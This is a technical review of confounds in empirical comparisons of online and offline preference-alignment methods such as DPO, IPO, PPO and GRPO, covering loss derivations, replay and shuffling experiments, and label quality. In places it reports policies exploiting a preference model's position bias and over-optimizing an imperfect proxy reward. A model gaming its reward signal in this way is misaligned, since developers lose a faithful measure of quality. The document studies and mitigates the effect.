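# Confounds in Empirical Comparisons of Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms

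## Online and offline alignment, and what a comparison can confuse

Alignment training adjusts a language model that already writes fluent text so that its responses match what people prefer or pass a check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. Offline methods train the model on responses and labels fixed before training begins. Online methods generate and label new responses during training. Most published comparisons favour online methods, but the two sides usually differ in more than the timing of the responses. Any such extra difference is a confound, meaning that it varies along with the factor under study, so either could explain the result.

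### From demonstrations to preferences

A pretrained model has learnt only to continue text. Developers first train it with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which it learns to predict good responses to a set of prompts, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. They then make two copies of the fine-tuned model and continue training one of them, called the policy. In this context, "policy", a term from reinforcement learning, means the model viewed as a probability distribution $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The other copy, the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually stays fixed, and developers use it to measure how far the policy has changed from it.

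The next stage needs comparisons between responses. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) points out that people often find it easier to say which of two responses is better than to write an expert one. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$. The labeler, which chooses between the two responses, can be a person, a language model, a model trained to score responses, or a program that checks answers.

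To turn choices into something a model can optimize, most methods rely on the Bradley-Terry model. It assumes that every response has a hidden score, or reward, $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of one response beating another depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2)=\sigma(\Delta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\Delta}}, \qquad \Delta=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2).$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring response's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. A reward model is a network that estimates these scores. Developers train it by minimizing $-\log\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$ over the preference pairs, which maximizes the modeled probability of the choices in the data.

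With a reward in hand, the goal of alignment becomes

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The first term favors responses with high reward, and the second penalizes the policy for drifting from the reference. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses. It is zero when the policy and reference agree and grows as they diverge, and a larger $\beta$ strengthens the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: a reward model is accurate only on responses similar to those it was trained on, and an unconstrained policy tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

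### The DPO loss

This objective has an exact solution. The best policy for a given reward is the reference model with each response reweighted by its reward,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible response, which is out of the question. But one can solve the equation for the reward, and get $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. The awkward term depends on the prompt alone. It is the same for both responses in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry difference. What remains is a loss for the policy itself, with no separate reward model, and this is direct preference optimization (DPO):

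$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,g(y_w)-g(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad g(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The average is over the preference pairs. The log ratio $g(y_w)$ measures how much more probable the preferred response is under the policy than under the reference, and $g(y_l)$ does the same for the rejected response. The loss falls as $g(y_w) - g(y_l)$ increases. The coefficient $\beta$ determines how strongly this difference affects the predicted preference. At $\beta=0.1$, a difference of 10 corresponds to a predicted probability of 73% that $y_w$ is preferred to $y_l$. Before the first update, the policy and reference are identical, so both log ratios are zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69.

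The gradient of the loss has one term that raises the probability of $y_w$ and another that lowers that of $y_l$, and it gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks incorrectly. Because only the difference between the two responses matters, the loss can fall even when the preferred response becomes less probable, as long as the rejected one loses probability faster. The loss doesn't depend on who wrote the responses or when, so it can be used with either old or new data.

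### The training loops

In offline DPO, developers collect two responses to each prompt from any available source, a labeler marks the better one, and the dataset then stays fixed. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of these pairs and updates the policy. The policy generates no text during training.

Online DPO generates responses during training. *Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a version in which each step samples two responses to a prompt from the current policy, uses a large language model to pick the better one, applies the DPO loss to that pair and updates the policy. Guo, Zhang and colleagues had Google's PaLM 2-L judge every pair in both orders and averaged the two results to cancel any bias towards the response shown first. The algorithm treats the sampled text and its label as constants when it computes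 the gradient, so once a pair is labeled, the update is the same calculation as in offline DPO.

The older method has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model to a fixed set of preference pairs. The policy then writes responses, the reward model scores them, and the update makes responses with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network, the value model, to predict a response's score, and the policy learns from the difference between the actual and predicted scores. PPO reuses each batch of responses for several updates, and it clips the ratio between new and old token probabilities to limit how far the policy moves as those responses become outdated. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) has no value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's average.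 For mathematics, an answer checker can replace the reward model.

PPO against a learned reward model is only partly online. It generates new responses during training, but the reward model that scores them was fitted to old preferences, and no new human judgement is added afterwards. This is why Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*, classify it as a form of offline model-based reinforcement learning. In theory, online and offline alignment can produce the same policy, so any gap between them in practice needs an explanation.

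### When the data arrive, and which model wrote them

Papers often conflate two distinctions, online versus offline and on-policy versus off-policy. The first is about whether responses and labels keep arriving during training, and the second is about whether the current policy or something else generated the responses. Reinforcement-learning researchers separated the two long ago. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses the term "offline" rather than "fully off-policy" because many off-policy algorithms keep collecting data as they learn. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) keep the same separation for language models in *Large Language Model Post-Training*. Elsewhere, shorthand is common. In *Humanline*, Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) say they use "online" for online on-policy training and "offline" for offline off-policy training, in line with the literature.

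Offline training can begin with on-policy data. Suppose a developer samples two responses per prompt from the SFT model, labels them, fixes the dataset and runs DPO from that same SFT model. The training is offline because no new data arrive. At the first update the data are on-policy, because the policy is still the model that generated them, and they gradually become off-policy as the policy changes. The original DPO recipe of Rafailov and colleagues has this form, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) describes a similar practice, generating a batch of on-policy pairs before training starts or resumes.

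Guo and colleagues class even a single round of samples from the starting model as off-policy, because the policy starts to change as soon as training begins. More usefully, they separate the mismatch between policy and data into an initial shift, which exists when another model generated the data, and a gradual shift, which grows as the policy moves away from where it began. A single round has only the gradual shift, while a public dataset generated by other models has both. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) describes the data of ordinary DPO as purely offline and off-policy, which fits the public dataset much better than the single round.

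Online training can also be partly offline. In semi-online training, the model that generates responses is refreshed only every $s$ updates. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests $s$ at 1 (fully online), 5, 10, 100 and infinity (offline). At $s=100$, the last update before a refresh uses responses from a policy 99 updates old. *BPO* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2024) similarly varies the number of labelling rounds while keeping the total number of labelled pairs constant. A single round is offline training, and a round at every step is on-policy training.

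In both of these designs, the offline baseline is a single round of training on data from the starting model. Guo and colleagues' offline arm instead learnt from existing sets of human preferences. The two kinds of study therefore measure online gains against different baselines, although both call them "offline DPO".

### What else changes

A paper that moves from offline DPO to online PPO typically changes everything in this table at once.

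| Factor | Offline DPO, as commonly run | Online PPO, as commonly run |
|---|---|---|
| Source of responses | Other models, people, or one round from the starting model | The current policy |
| Labeler | People or a large language model, once | A reward model, at every step |
| Pair selection | The two responses that the dataset happens to hold | No pairs; every response gets a score |
| Loss | DPO | Clipped policy gradient |
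| Reference model | One fixed copy | A fixed copy for the KL charge and a recent copy for clipping |
| Compute | Updates to the policy | The same, plus generation, a reward model and a value model |
| Tuning | Often default settings | Often a search, because PPO is sensitive to its settings |
| Exposure to the judge's biases | Through the stored labels only | Through direct optimization of a reward model that may share them |

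The judge in the last row is the language model that compares responses after training. The result is usually a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge picks the policy's response over a baseline's.

Even careful studies leave several differences uncontrolled. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) gave both methods the same starting model and preference data, and had PPO generate responses to prompts from that data. Across five datasets, PPO scored an average of 0.7 points higher on a suite of 11 benchmarks. This is a fair comparison of the two pipelines, but it cannot isolate the effect of sampling, because PPO also had a different loss, a reward model, a value model and more computation. Tajwar and colleagues show that changing the loss can itself change several things. They separate on-policy sampling from the reuse of samples and from the "negative gradient",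 the explicit push against bad responses. PPO has all three, DPO has only the negative gradient, and plain fine-tuning on preferred responses has none.

Replacing PPO with online DPO removes the difference in loss from the comparison, but other differences remain. In the main comparison by Guo and colleagues, people labelled the offline pairs and PaLM 2-L labelled the online ones, so the labeler changed together with the source. They used a different model, Gemini Pro, as the automatic judge to reduce the risk of rewarding the labeler's quirks. Xu and colleagues keep the labeler constant by using a single reward model in every arm, but they also use that model to evaluate the results, which may favor its quirks. Pair selection can also differ, and this is easier to overlook. For open-ended prompts, Lanchantin and colleagues pair the highest-scoring response in a group with the lowest, which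 gives a sharper contrast than two arbitrary responses would. For mathematics, they pair a correct answer with an incorrect one and skip any prompt on which the whole group is right or wrong. As the policy improves, the skipped prompts change, so an online run gradually trains on a different selection of problems from an offline run with the same list.

### When sampling can take the credit

A difference can be attributed to sampling only if both arms use the same starting model, prompts, labeler, rule for forming pairs, loss and treatment of the reference model. They also need equal tuning effort and a judge with no special affinity to the labeler. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) come close to this design in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*. They use one loss, a squared-error relative of DPO called IPO, and vary the source of the responses.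 They chose not to use PPO because it is unclear how to run it offline.

Even there, the two arms differed in their labels and tuning. A larger model standing in for true human preference labelled the offline pairs, while the online arm relied on a smaller model trained on those labels, so the offline labels were more faithful. The offline arm was also tuned over learning rates, regularization strengths and training lengths, while the online arm used one set of settings. Both differences favoured the offline arm, so neither can have created a lead for online training, though they may have hidden part of one.

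Online and offline methods can't be matched on both the number of updates and the amount of computation, because the online method uses more computation per update to generate responses. Tang and colleagues set compute aside and compare policies at equal KL divergence from the SFT model, treating this divergence as the budget. That choice is defensible, but a developer with a fixed number of processors might reasonably match compute instead.

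Suppose a laboratory compares offline DPO with online DPO and reports win rates of 50% and 60% against a common baseline. Several differences other than online sampling could contribute to this gap. The offline arm used a public dataset with human labels, a single default learning rate and a fixed reference model. The online arm used a reward model as labeler, the best of six learning rates and a periodically refreshed reference model. The reward model and the judge are also both biased towards long answers.

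The laboratory then improves the offline arm without generating any new training responses. It relabels the stored pairs with the reward model, and the win rate rises to 55%. Three of those five points come from more consistent labels. The other two come from the shared bias towards length, and both arms would lose them under a judge without that bias. Trying the same six learning rates brings the offline arm to 58%, and refreshing its reference model on the online schedule brings it to 60%. The original ten-point gap was a real difference between the two pipelines, but sampling contributed nothing to it. Because these factors interact, each change might have received a different share of the ten points if the laboratory had made them in another order, but sampling's share would still be zero.

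## The source of the responses, with loss and preference data held fixed

Much of the later work on the source of the responses is a reply to a 2024 experiment by Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They did not assume that online training would do better. In most reinforcement learning, an agent collects true rewards from its environment as it acts during training, which gives it new information. An online arm gets no such information when its labeler was fitted to the same preference pairs that the offline arm trains on.

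### One loss, two sources

Identity preference optimization (IPO) uses the same log ratios $g(y)$ as DPO. With $\mu$ for the distribution that the responses come from, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)\sim\mu}\Big[\Big(g(y_w)-g(y_l)-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2\Big].$$

IPO sets a target of $1/(2\beta)$ for the difference between the two log ratios. The paper's main text prints the target as $\beta/2$, but its appendix implies $1/(2\beta)$, and only that version makes a larger $\beta$ regularize more strongly, as intended. At $\beta=0.1$ the target is 5, so training raises the odds of the winner over the loser to about 148 times their value under the reference model and then stops. DPO has no such stopping point. In the offline arm $\mu$ is a fixed dataset, and in the online arm it is the current policy.

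Tang and colleagues used four preference datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and side-by-side votes from Chat Arena, a public site where people compare chatbots. For each dataset, they trained an 11-billion-parameter preference model on the original labels and used it to relabel every training pair. This gold model then stood in for human preference. The offline arm trained directly on the relabelled pairs. For the online arm, they fitted a 770-million-parameter proxy model to those pairs and used it to pick the better of two responses sampled from the current policy. Both policies also had 770 million parameters and started from the same SFT checkpoint.

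The offline baseline was stronger than usual because the starting checkpoint had been fine-tuned on both responses of every pair in all four datasets, so it already generated text much like the stored responses. A developer who uses an existing public dataset normally starts with a larger mismatch between the policy's outputs and the dataset's responses.

A preference model of this kind takes two responses together as input and tends to favor one position. Randomizing the order during training removed only some of this bias, and the online policy could easily exploit the rest. The team therefore scored each pair in both orders and used the sign of the difference. An offline policy can't exploit a labeler in this way because the labeler never scores its new responses.

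### Win rate against KL budget

The main result is a set of scatter plots, one for each dataset, in which each point is a checkpoint from a training run. The horizontal axis is KL divergence from the SFT model, and the vertical axis is win rate against a fixed opponent, as judged by the gold model. In both arms the win rate first rises with KL and then falls. This is over-optimization, in which optimizing an imperfect proxy for preference eventually makes the responses worse by the true standard.

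At the same KL, the online policies generally won more often. Their best checkpoints also beat the best offline ones on all four datasets, even though only the offline checkpoints were chosen from a sweep of settings. The lead was large on summarization and helpfulness and smaller on Chat Arena and harmlessness. The gap between the best checkpoints doesn't depend on using KL as the budget.

One account of why offline training gets less from each unit of KL comes from Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling*. Write $\rho$ for $g(y_w)-g(y_l)$ and expand the square in the IPO loss:

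$$\Big(\rho-\frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2=\rho^2-\frac{\rho}{\beta}+\frac{1}{4\beta^2}.$$

The middle term pushes the winner and loser apart, and $\rho^2$ keeps the policy near the reference. If the pairs come from the current policy, the average gradient of $\rho^2$ is proportional to the gradient of the KL divergence, so the loss contains a true KL penalty. If the pairs come from a fixed dataset, $\rho^2$ constrains the policy only on the stored responses. The policy can then shift probability to unlabelled responses, which increases the KL divergence without necessarily improving the policy.

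Nguyen and colleagues tried to correct this without new samples. They multiplied each stored pair's loss by the probability of its two responses under the current policy, divided by their probability under the reference. In expectation, the weighted loss equals the online loss, provided that the reference can produce everything the policy can. When the policy has drifted far from the reference, most weights are near zero and a few are enormous, so the method caps the weights. It reduced over-optimization, most of all when regularization was weak. Part of the offline deficit therefore comes from how the loss weights the stored responses, though weighting cannot supply responses missing from the dataset.

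### Replaying the online run

The online arm may win simply because it trains on a wider range of responses. To test this, Tang and colleagues saved all 4,000 batches of 32 response pairs that the online run generated, along with the proxy's labels, and trained an offline learner on them.

They first replayed the online run's batches offline in their original order. The offline learner started from the same SFT weights and used the same settings, so in theory it had to make exactly the same updates. In practice the two runs nearly matched, with training statistics agreeing to about 0.1% for most of the run and the final policies performing alike. This took care, because losing one or two batches, or splitting the same text into different tokens, made the learning curves diverge drastically. An offline run can thus match an online one if it receives the same data in the same order, so generating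 responses during training has no effect apart from the sequence of data it produces.

The design comes from *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney, 2021), which paired an active agent that played Atari games with a passive agent that trained on the same batches in the same order. Across 57 games, the passive agent generally failed to learn adequately from data that was enough for the active agent. But those two agents started from different random weights. The ordered replay in the alignment study starts from identical weights, so it is closer to a check on the software than a test of a hypothesis.

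Ostrovski and colleagues also froze a partly trained agent and kept training a copy of it, with identical starting weights, on data from the frozen agent's play. The copy's performance decayed quickly in all but the easiest games, even though its data was on-policy at the outset. This setup resembles training on one round of samples from the starting model. However, their agents learned by estimating the value of each action and were not tied to a reference model, so the decay may not carry over to IPO.

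Shuffling the online run's saved batches was the informative test. The shuffled run used the same prompts, responses, proxy labels and loss as the online run, and differed only in the order of the data. On most datasets, it performed only slightly better than ordinary offline training and much worse than the online run. Label quality can't explain the gap between the shuffled and online runs, because their labels were identical. On Chat Arena, however, the shuffled run came much closer to the online run, and randomness in training and evaluation might explain the remaining gap. Tang and colleagues also varied the amount of shuffling. Light shuffling, which makes the data slightly stale, did not hurt performance, but heavier shuffling did.

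Shuffling, however, both breaks the match between each batch and the policy learning from it and moves weak early responses to the end of training, where they may undo progress. A later study, *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts* (Sheng, Gu and colleagues, 2026), separates these effects by replaying responses archived over 1,000 steps of an online run on mathematics problems. The run trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base with MaxRL, a policy-gradient method related to GRPO, and an answer checker labeled the responses.

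Replaying the original updates in order failed this time. Accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, rose at first and then fell almost to zero by step 100. Sheng and colleagues attribute the collapse to the average reward that such methods subtract from each score. While the learner is identical to the policy that wrote the responses, the effect of the subtraction cancels out on average. Once small numerical differences arise between the two, the subtraction amplifies them by pushing the learner further from that policy. The IPO replay did not collapse, and Tang and colleagues attribute part of its stability to regularization towards the SFT model.

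Sheng and colleagues then dropped the rewards and trained the base model to imitate every archived response, right or wrong, with one update per batch. With the batches in their original order, the model stayed within an average of about one percentage point of the online learning curve on each of four benchmarks. With the batches shuffled, it ended lower. With the order reversed, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 57% to 70% in the first 100 updates, close to the final online score, then fell back to about 57% as training reached the earliest batches.

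The reversed run improved fastest at the start, when its data was furthest from the learner's own distribution. So for imitation, performance depended on which policy had written the most recent batches, and hardly at all on how well the data matched the learner. Some of the harm from shuffling in the earlier study may likewise have come from weak responses arriving late. This can't be the whole explanation for contrastive losses such as IPO and DPO, which raise the probability of one response relative to another, because removing the weak responses did not help.

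### Pairs from stronger policies

Tang and colleagues removed them by sampling both responses in every pair from the final online policy, which had a very high win rate. The gold model labelled the pairs, and the offline learner trained for up to 20,000 steps at several learning rates. The learner improved slightly on the SFT model and then stalled at low win rates. Two further datasets varied the distance from the starting policy and the contrast within each pair.

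| Source of the two responses | Sides close to the starting policy | Result of offline IPO |
|---|---|---|
| The stored dataset | Both, approximately | Hard to beat |
| SFT model and online policy at step 800 | One | Similar to the stored dataset; the better of the two depends on the task |
| Online policies at steps 800 and 4,000 | Neither | Poor, despite the strong contrast |
| Online policy at step 4,000, twice | Neither | Little gain over the SFT model |

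Having at least one response in each pair come from near the starting policy helped more than the contrast between the responses or their quality did. If both responses are improbable under the policy being trained, a contrastive loss can reach its target by adjusting their tiny probabilities, with little change to the text the policy produces.

The team presented the failure of the strong data as a case that theory doesn't predict. With full coverage, the optimum of the offline IPO loss is

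$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,p(y\succ\mu)/\beta},$$

where $p(y\succ\mu)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response from the policy that generated the data. They read this as a promise to improve on $\mu$. The promise is weaker than that. The formula reweights the SFT model, so if $\mu$ has moved far from the SFT model, the optimum can fall short of $\mu$ without any contradiction. That the learner barely improved on its own starting point is harder to reconcile with the theory, and their suggested cause is plausible: a trained policy covers only a small part of the space of responses, whereas the derivation assumes that it covers all of it.

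Imitation again gives a different result. When Sheng and colleagues trained the base model only on the 4,096 responses from the last online step, it came within one percentage point of the online model on two mathematics benchmarks and on the Knights and Knaves logic puzzles. Training on this one batch cut the gap on the puzzles from 71.9 points to 0.9. A smaller model, SmolLM2-360M, needed more batches. Its gap on grade-school mathematics was 5.2 points after training on the last batch, 3.0 after the last 5 and 0.9 after the last 50.

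Data from a strong final policy were therefore nearly sufficient in one study and almost useless in the other. The choice of loss is the most likely reason, although the tasks, models and labelers also differed. Neither result offers a way to avoid online training, because the strong policy itself comes from online training. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* suggests a possible alternative by proving, under its assumptions, that DPO can converge in two rounds with a sampling scheme built on a design computed before training.

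### A loss without contrast, and larger policies

The Google DeepMind team tested the role of the loss directly with Best-of-2, which discards the losing response and trains the policy to imitate the winner:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Bo2}}=-\,\mathbb{E}_{(y_w,y_l)\sim\mu}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)\big].$$

The online arm kept its lead on two of the three datasets in this test. On Chat Arena the gap vanished, and the offline policies did slightly better at high KL. The shuffled online data, which had fallen short under IPO, now performed about as well as the online run. Under Best-of-2, therefore, the range and quality of the responses explain the online lead, and their order adds little. The shuffled run of Sheng and colleagues fell short, but it imitated every response, including the wrong ones, whereas Best-of-2 keeps only the winning responses.

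Tang and colleagues also trained policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters. For each size, they took the 90th percentile of performance over all runs and divided it by the same figure for online training. On two of three tasks, the shortfall from training on the shuffled data shrank markedly as the policies got larger. The shortfall from ordinary offline training shrank much more slowly, and they could not tell whether it would level off. The Chat Arena results were unclear.

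Other training conditions changed with model size. As the models grew, the batch fell from 32 pairs to 16 and then 8, with fewer training steps. The largest model saw about half of the SFT data once, while the smallest went over it three or four times. Every online policy, whatever its size, also learned from the same 770-million-parameter proxy, while the offline policies had gold labels. A larger offline policy may have caught up partly because the proxy limited the online one. The team expected a larger proxy to raise the online peak and widen the gap again.

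*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) found a similar pattern with DPO on a counselling task. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model did clearly better when trained on its own responses than on a fixed dataset, but an 8-billion-parameter model trained on its own responses only matched the best checkpoints from offline training. The "online" training used a single round of samples from the base model, so the comparison tests the source of the responses more than their timing. Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend.

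### Better at classifying, worse at generating

A policy trained with a contrastive loss is also a classifier that labels response $y_1$ as better than $y_2$ if $g(y_1)-g(y_2)$ is positive. Tang and colleagues suspected that the proxy's advantage came from classifying pairs more accurately than an offline policy could, which would make it a better source of information.

The results supported the first half of this idea. The proxy models reached 70% to 90% accuracy on their training pairs, while offline policies peaked at around 70%. The proxy models were also more accurate than either kind of policy on responses generated during an online run, although their accuracy declined as the online policy moved away from the proxies' training data.

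The team's explanation was that a policy has to rank responses through the probabilities it assigns to whole responses, which is harder than outputting one number. They also noted that their proxy had the advantage of seeing both responses together, and that a model scoring each response separately would make a fairer comparison. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, using the same data, loss and language model for the policy and a separate reward model. The reward model still generalized better, which they attribute to the policy's heavier reliance on superficial cues in individual tokens.

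The results did not support the second half of the idea. Among the offline policies, accuracy on the preference dataset had little correlation with win rate. The online policies generated better responses, but their accuracy on that dataset stayed just below 50%, no better than guessing. No policy, online or offline, could judge pairs of its own samples significantly better than chance.

A shift of probability to responses outside the stored pairs would explain these facts. Suppose that offline training makes a stored winner 10 times less likely and the stored loser 1,000 times less likely. The policy now classifies the pair correctly, but the probability taken from both has gone to other responses, about which the pair contains no information. Consistent with this, the average log probability of the stored winners fell in every arm, and it fell furthest in the offline one. An online learner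 adjusts responses that it is likely to produce, so each update directly affects its output. It also never trains on a fixed set of pairs long enough to become good at classifying them.

The metric explains part of the mismatch. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that accuracy on stored pairs does not account for how often the model would generate either response. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) also distinguishes two kinds of accuracy. The first is how often the policy gives the better response a higher probability than the worse one. The second is how often the policy has raised the better response's probability more, relative to the reference model. The figures above are of the second kind, so a policy can score well on them and still be more likely to write the worse response.

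### Labels, prompts and the opponent

The online arm won despite its less faithful proxy labels, but proxy labels could be an advantage in other experiments. Human labels are noisy, unlike the consistent labels from a gold model, and a proxy fitted to human labels can average out some of the noise that an offline policy would train on directly.

The handicap can also be large enough to reverse the outcome. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) used one weak language model to label data for both offline and online training with a confidence-weighted version of DPO. The offline arm, whose responses resembled the labeler's training data more than the fresh samples did, performed consistently better. The proxy in the Google DeepMind study also degraded as the policy drifted, but evidently not fast enough to cancel the online advantage.

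The evaluation prompts came from the training set, and Tang and colleagues state that they did not study generalization to new ones. Both arms had trained on these prompts, but only the online arm had received feedback on its own answers to them. If part of what it learned was specific to those prompts, its lead would be smaller on unseen ones. The experiment shows which arm optimizes better, but not how much of the lead would remain on new prompts.

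The opponent is the least conventional part of the design. The team measured every policy against one fixed policy, trained online with the gold model as its labeler and meant to represent the best achievable performance. But the ranking of two policies can depend on the opponent, even if every response has a fixed Bradley-Terry score. For example, a steady policy might produce only responses that score 1, while an erratic one produces responses that score 3 half the time and −1.5 the other half. Against an opponent that always scores 3, the steady policy wins 12% of the time and the erratic one 26%, because only the erratic policy's better responses can match the opponent's. Against an opponent that always scores −1, they win 88% and 68%, because the erratic policy's worse responses often lose to an opponent that the steady policy usually beats.

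The gold model compares responses jointly, so its preferences need not be consistent with any fixed score for each response. An opponent trained online may also share tendencies with the online arm, though it isn't obvious which arm that would help. Win rates against the SFT model, or directly between the two arms, would have shown whether the lead depends on the opponent.

### The same question in later experiments

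The online lead held in at least one close replication with a different judge and model family. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) used DPO in both arms with the same checkpoint, preference data, hyperparameters and number of updates, and the online arm still produced better summaries. They question whether on-policy sampling explains the lead, since its labels add no information beyond the offline data, and they propose another explanation. However, the online arm also selected pairs differently, drawing 25 responses per prompt and keeping the best and the worst.

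The results are less uniform when the labeler is held fixed and the model varies. Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, used DPO to train three models on either a public dataset's responses or the model's own, with a single preference model labelling both. On the separate prompts of the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gained 9.5 points from its own responses and 3.1 from the public ones. Zephyr-7B gained more from the public responses (12.7 points) than from its own (5.6). Phi-2, the smallest model, lost 1.6 points when trained on its own responses and gained 0.2 when trained on the public ones.

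After one round on the public data, however, Zephyr gained 12.5 points from its own responses and only 3.0 from more of the public ones. Sun and colleagues conclude that a model first needs diverse examples, then benefits from its own samples once those are good enough. The policies in the 2024 study had already trained on the stored responses during SFT, so they may have started in the later stage.

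Another way to vary the source is to swap the model that generates the pairs. *CroCo* (2026), a study of multilingual tuning, trained the 9-billion-parameter EuroLLM on pairs written by a 3-billion-parameter model and kept the rest of the pipeline unchanged. Scores rose by at most 1.7 points over the baseline and often stayed flat or fell, whereas training on EuroLLM's own pairs had improved them in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes this to the data's source rather than their quality, but a smaller model probably also writes weaker responses, so this swap alone can't separate the effect of source from that of quality.

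Whether a gap appears can depend on the number of labels. *How to Spend Your Oracle Budget* (2026) compared online and offline DPO for tuning a protein structure model, with equal numbers of calls to an exact scorer. With 100 calls, the two barely differed. With 1,000, the online arm reached a mean structural similarity of 0.71 out of 1, while the offline arm stayed between 0.55 and 0.57 at every budget. These figures come from five random seeds on a single protein.

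The reward can also determine whether online and offline methods perform differently. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) compared GRPO with an offline DPO variant that builds its pairs from group-relative rewards, starting both from the same SFT checkpoint. GRPO became unstable with a multi-component reward, but the gap between the methods disappeared with a single reward for the final search result. Because the two methods used different losses, the instability may come from how GRPO handles the multi-component reward and have little to do with training on fresh samples.

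## The age and origin of offline responses

An offline dataset may contain old samples from the model being trained, samples from stronger or weaker models, or text written by people. *DCRM* (2025), a study of the quality of response pairs, sorts common preference datasets by the source of their responses. In some, one model generates both responses and a reward model picks the winner. In others, different models generate the responses, and a reward model or a language model compares them. In the rest, the stronger model's response always wins, without any comparison. With this last kind of dataset, a policy can lower its DPO loss by learning to tell the two models' responses apart, even on prompts where the weaker model gave the better answer.

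The term "on-policy" is also used loosely. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* applies it to pairs from a recent checkpoint as well as from the current policy, and describes mixing such pairs with existing off-policy sets. It helps to separate a response's age (the number of policy updates since it was written) from its origin (the model or person that wrote it). The three main experiments on age and origin, reported in Lanchantin et al., Sun et al. and *CroCo*, all used responses written by models, so their results may not extend to human text.

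### Old samples from the same model

Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta started every run from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and varied the age of the responses by changing $s$, the number of updates between refreshes of the generating model. Each task had one labeler. For mathematics, the program Math-Verify checked final answers to problems from the NuminaMath collection. For instruction following, the reward model Athene-RM-8B scored responses to 1,000 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. The team also ran GRPO, but only at $s=1$, because they considered its theory unclear for older samples.

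The table gives accuracy on Math500, the win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 with GPT-4-1106 as judge, and the score on Arena-Hard, another set of open-ended prompts, with GPT-4o as judge. The AlpacaEval win rates are corrected for the judge's bias toward longer answers.

| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 47.4 | 27.3 | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO ($s=\infty$) | 53.7 | 53.2 | 38.2 |
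| Semi-online DPO ($s=100$) | 58.9 | Too unstable | Too unstable |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=10$) | 57.2 | 81.6 | 43.0 |
| Semi-online DPO ($s=5$) | Not reported | 78.7 | 49.8 |
| Online DPO ($s=1$) | 58.7 | 83.1 | 50.4 |
| GRPO ($s=1$) | 58.1 | 75.2 | 54.3 |

On mathematics, using responses up to 99 updates old did not measurably lower scores. The semi-online and online DPO runs scored between 57.2 and 58.9, with no consistent trend by response age and standard errors of just over one point. On the team's own NuminaMath test problems, they scored between 39.3 and 39.6, compared with 36.4 for offline DPO. With 64 problems per batch, the generator at $s=100$ processes 6,400 problems between refreshes.

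The offline run scored five points lower than the online run on Math500, but the age of the responses was not the only difference between them. Although the appendix lists the same learning rate, $\beta$, batch size and gradient clipping for every DPO run on mathematics, the offline run kept its reference model fixed, while the semi-online and online runs updated theirs. This difference may account for some of the five-point gap.

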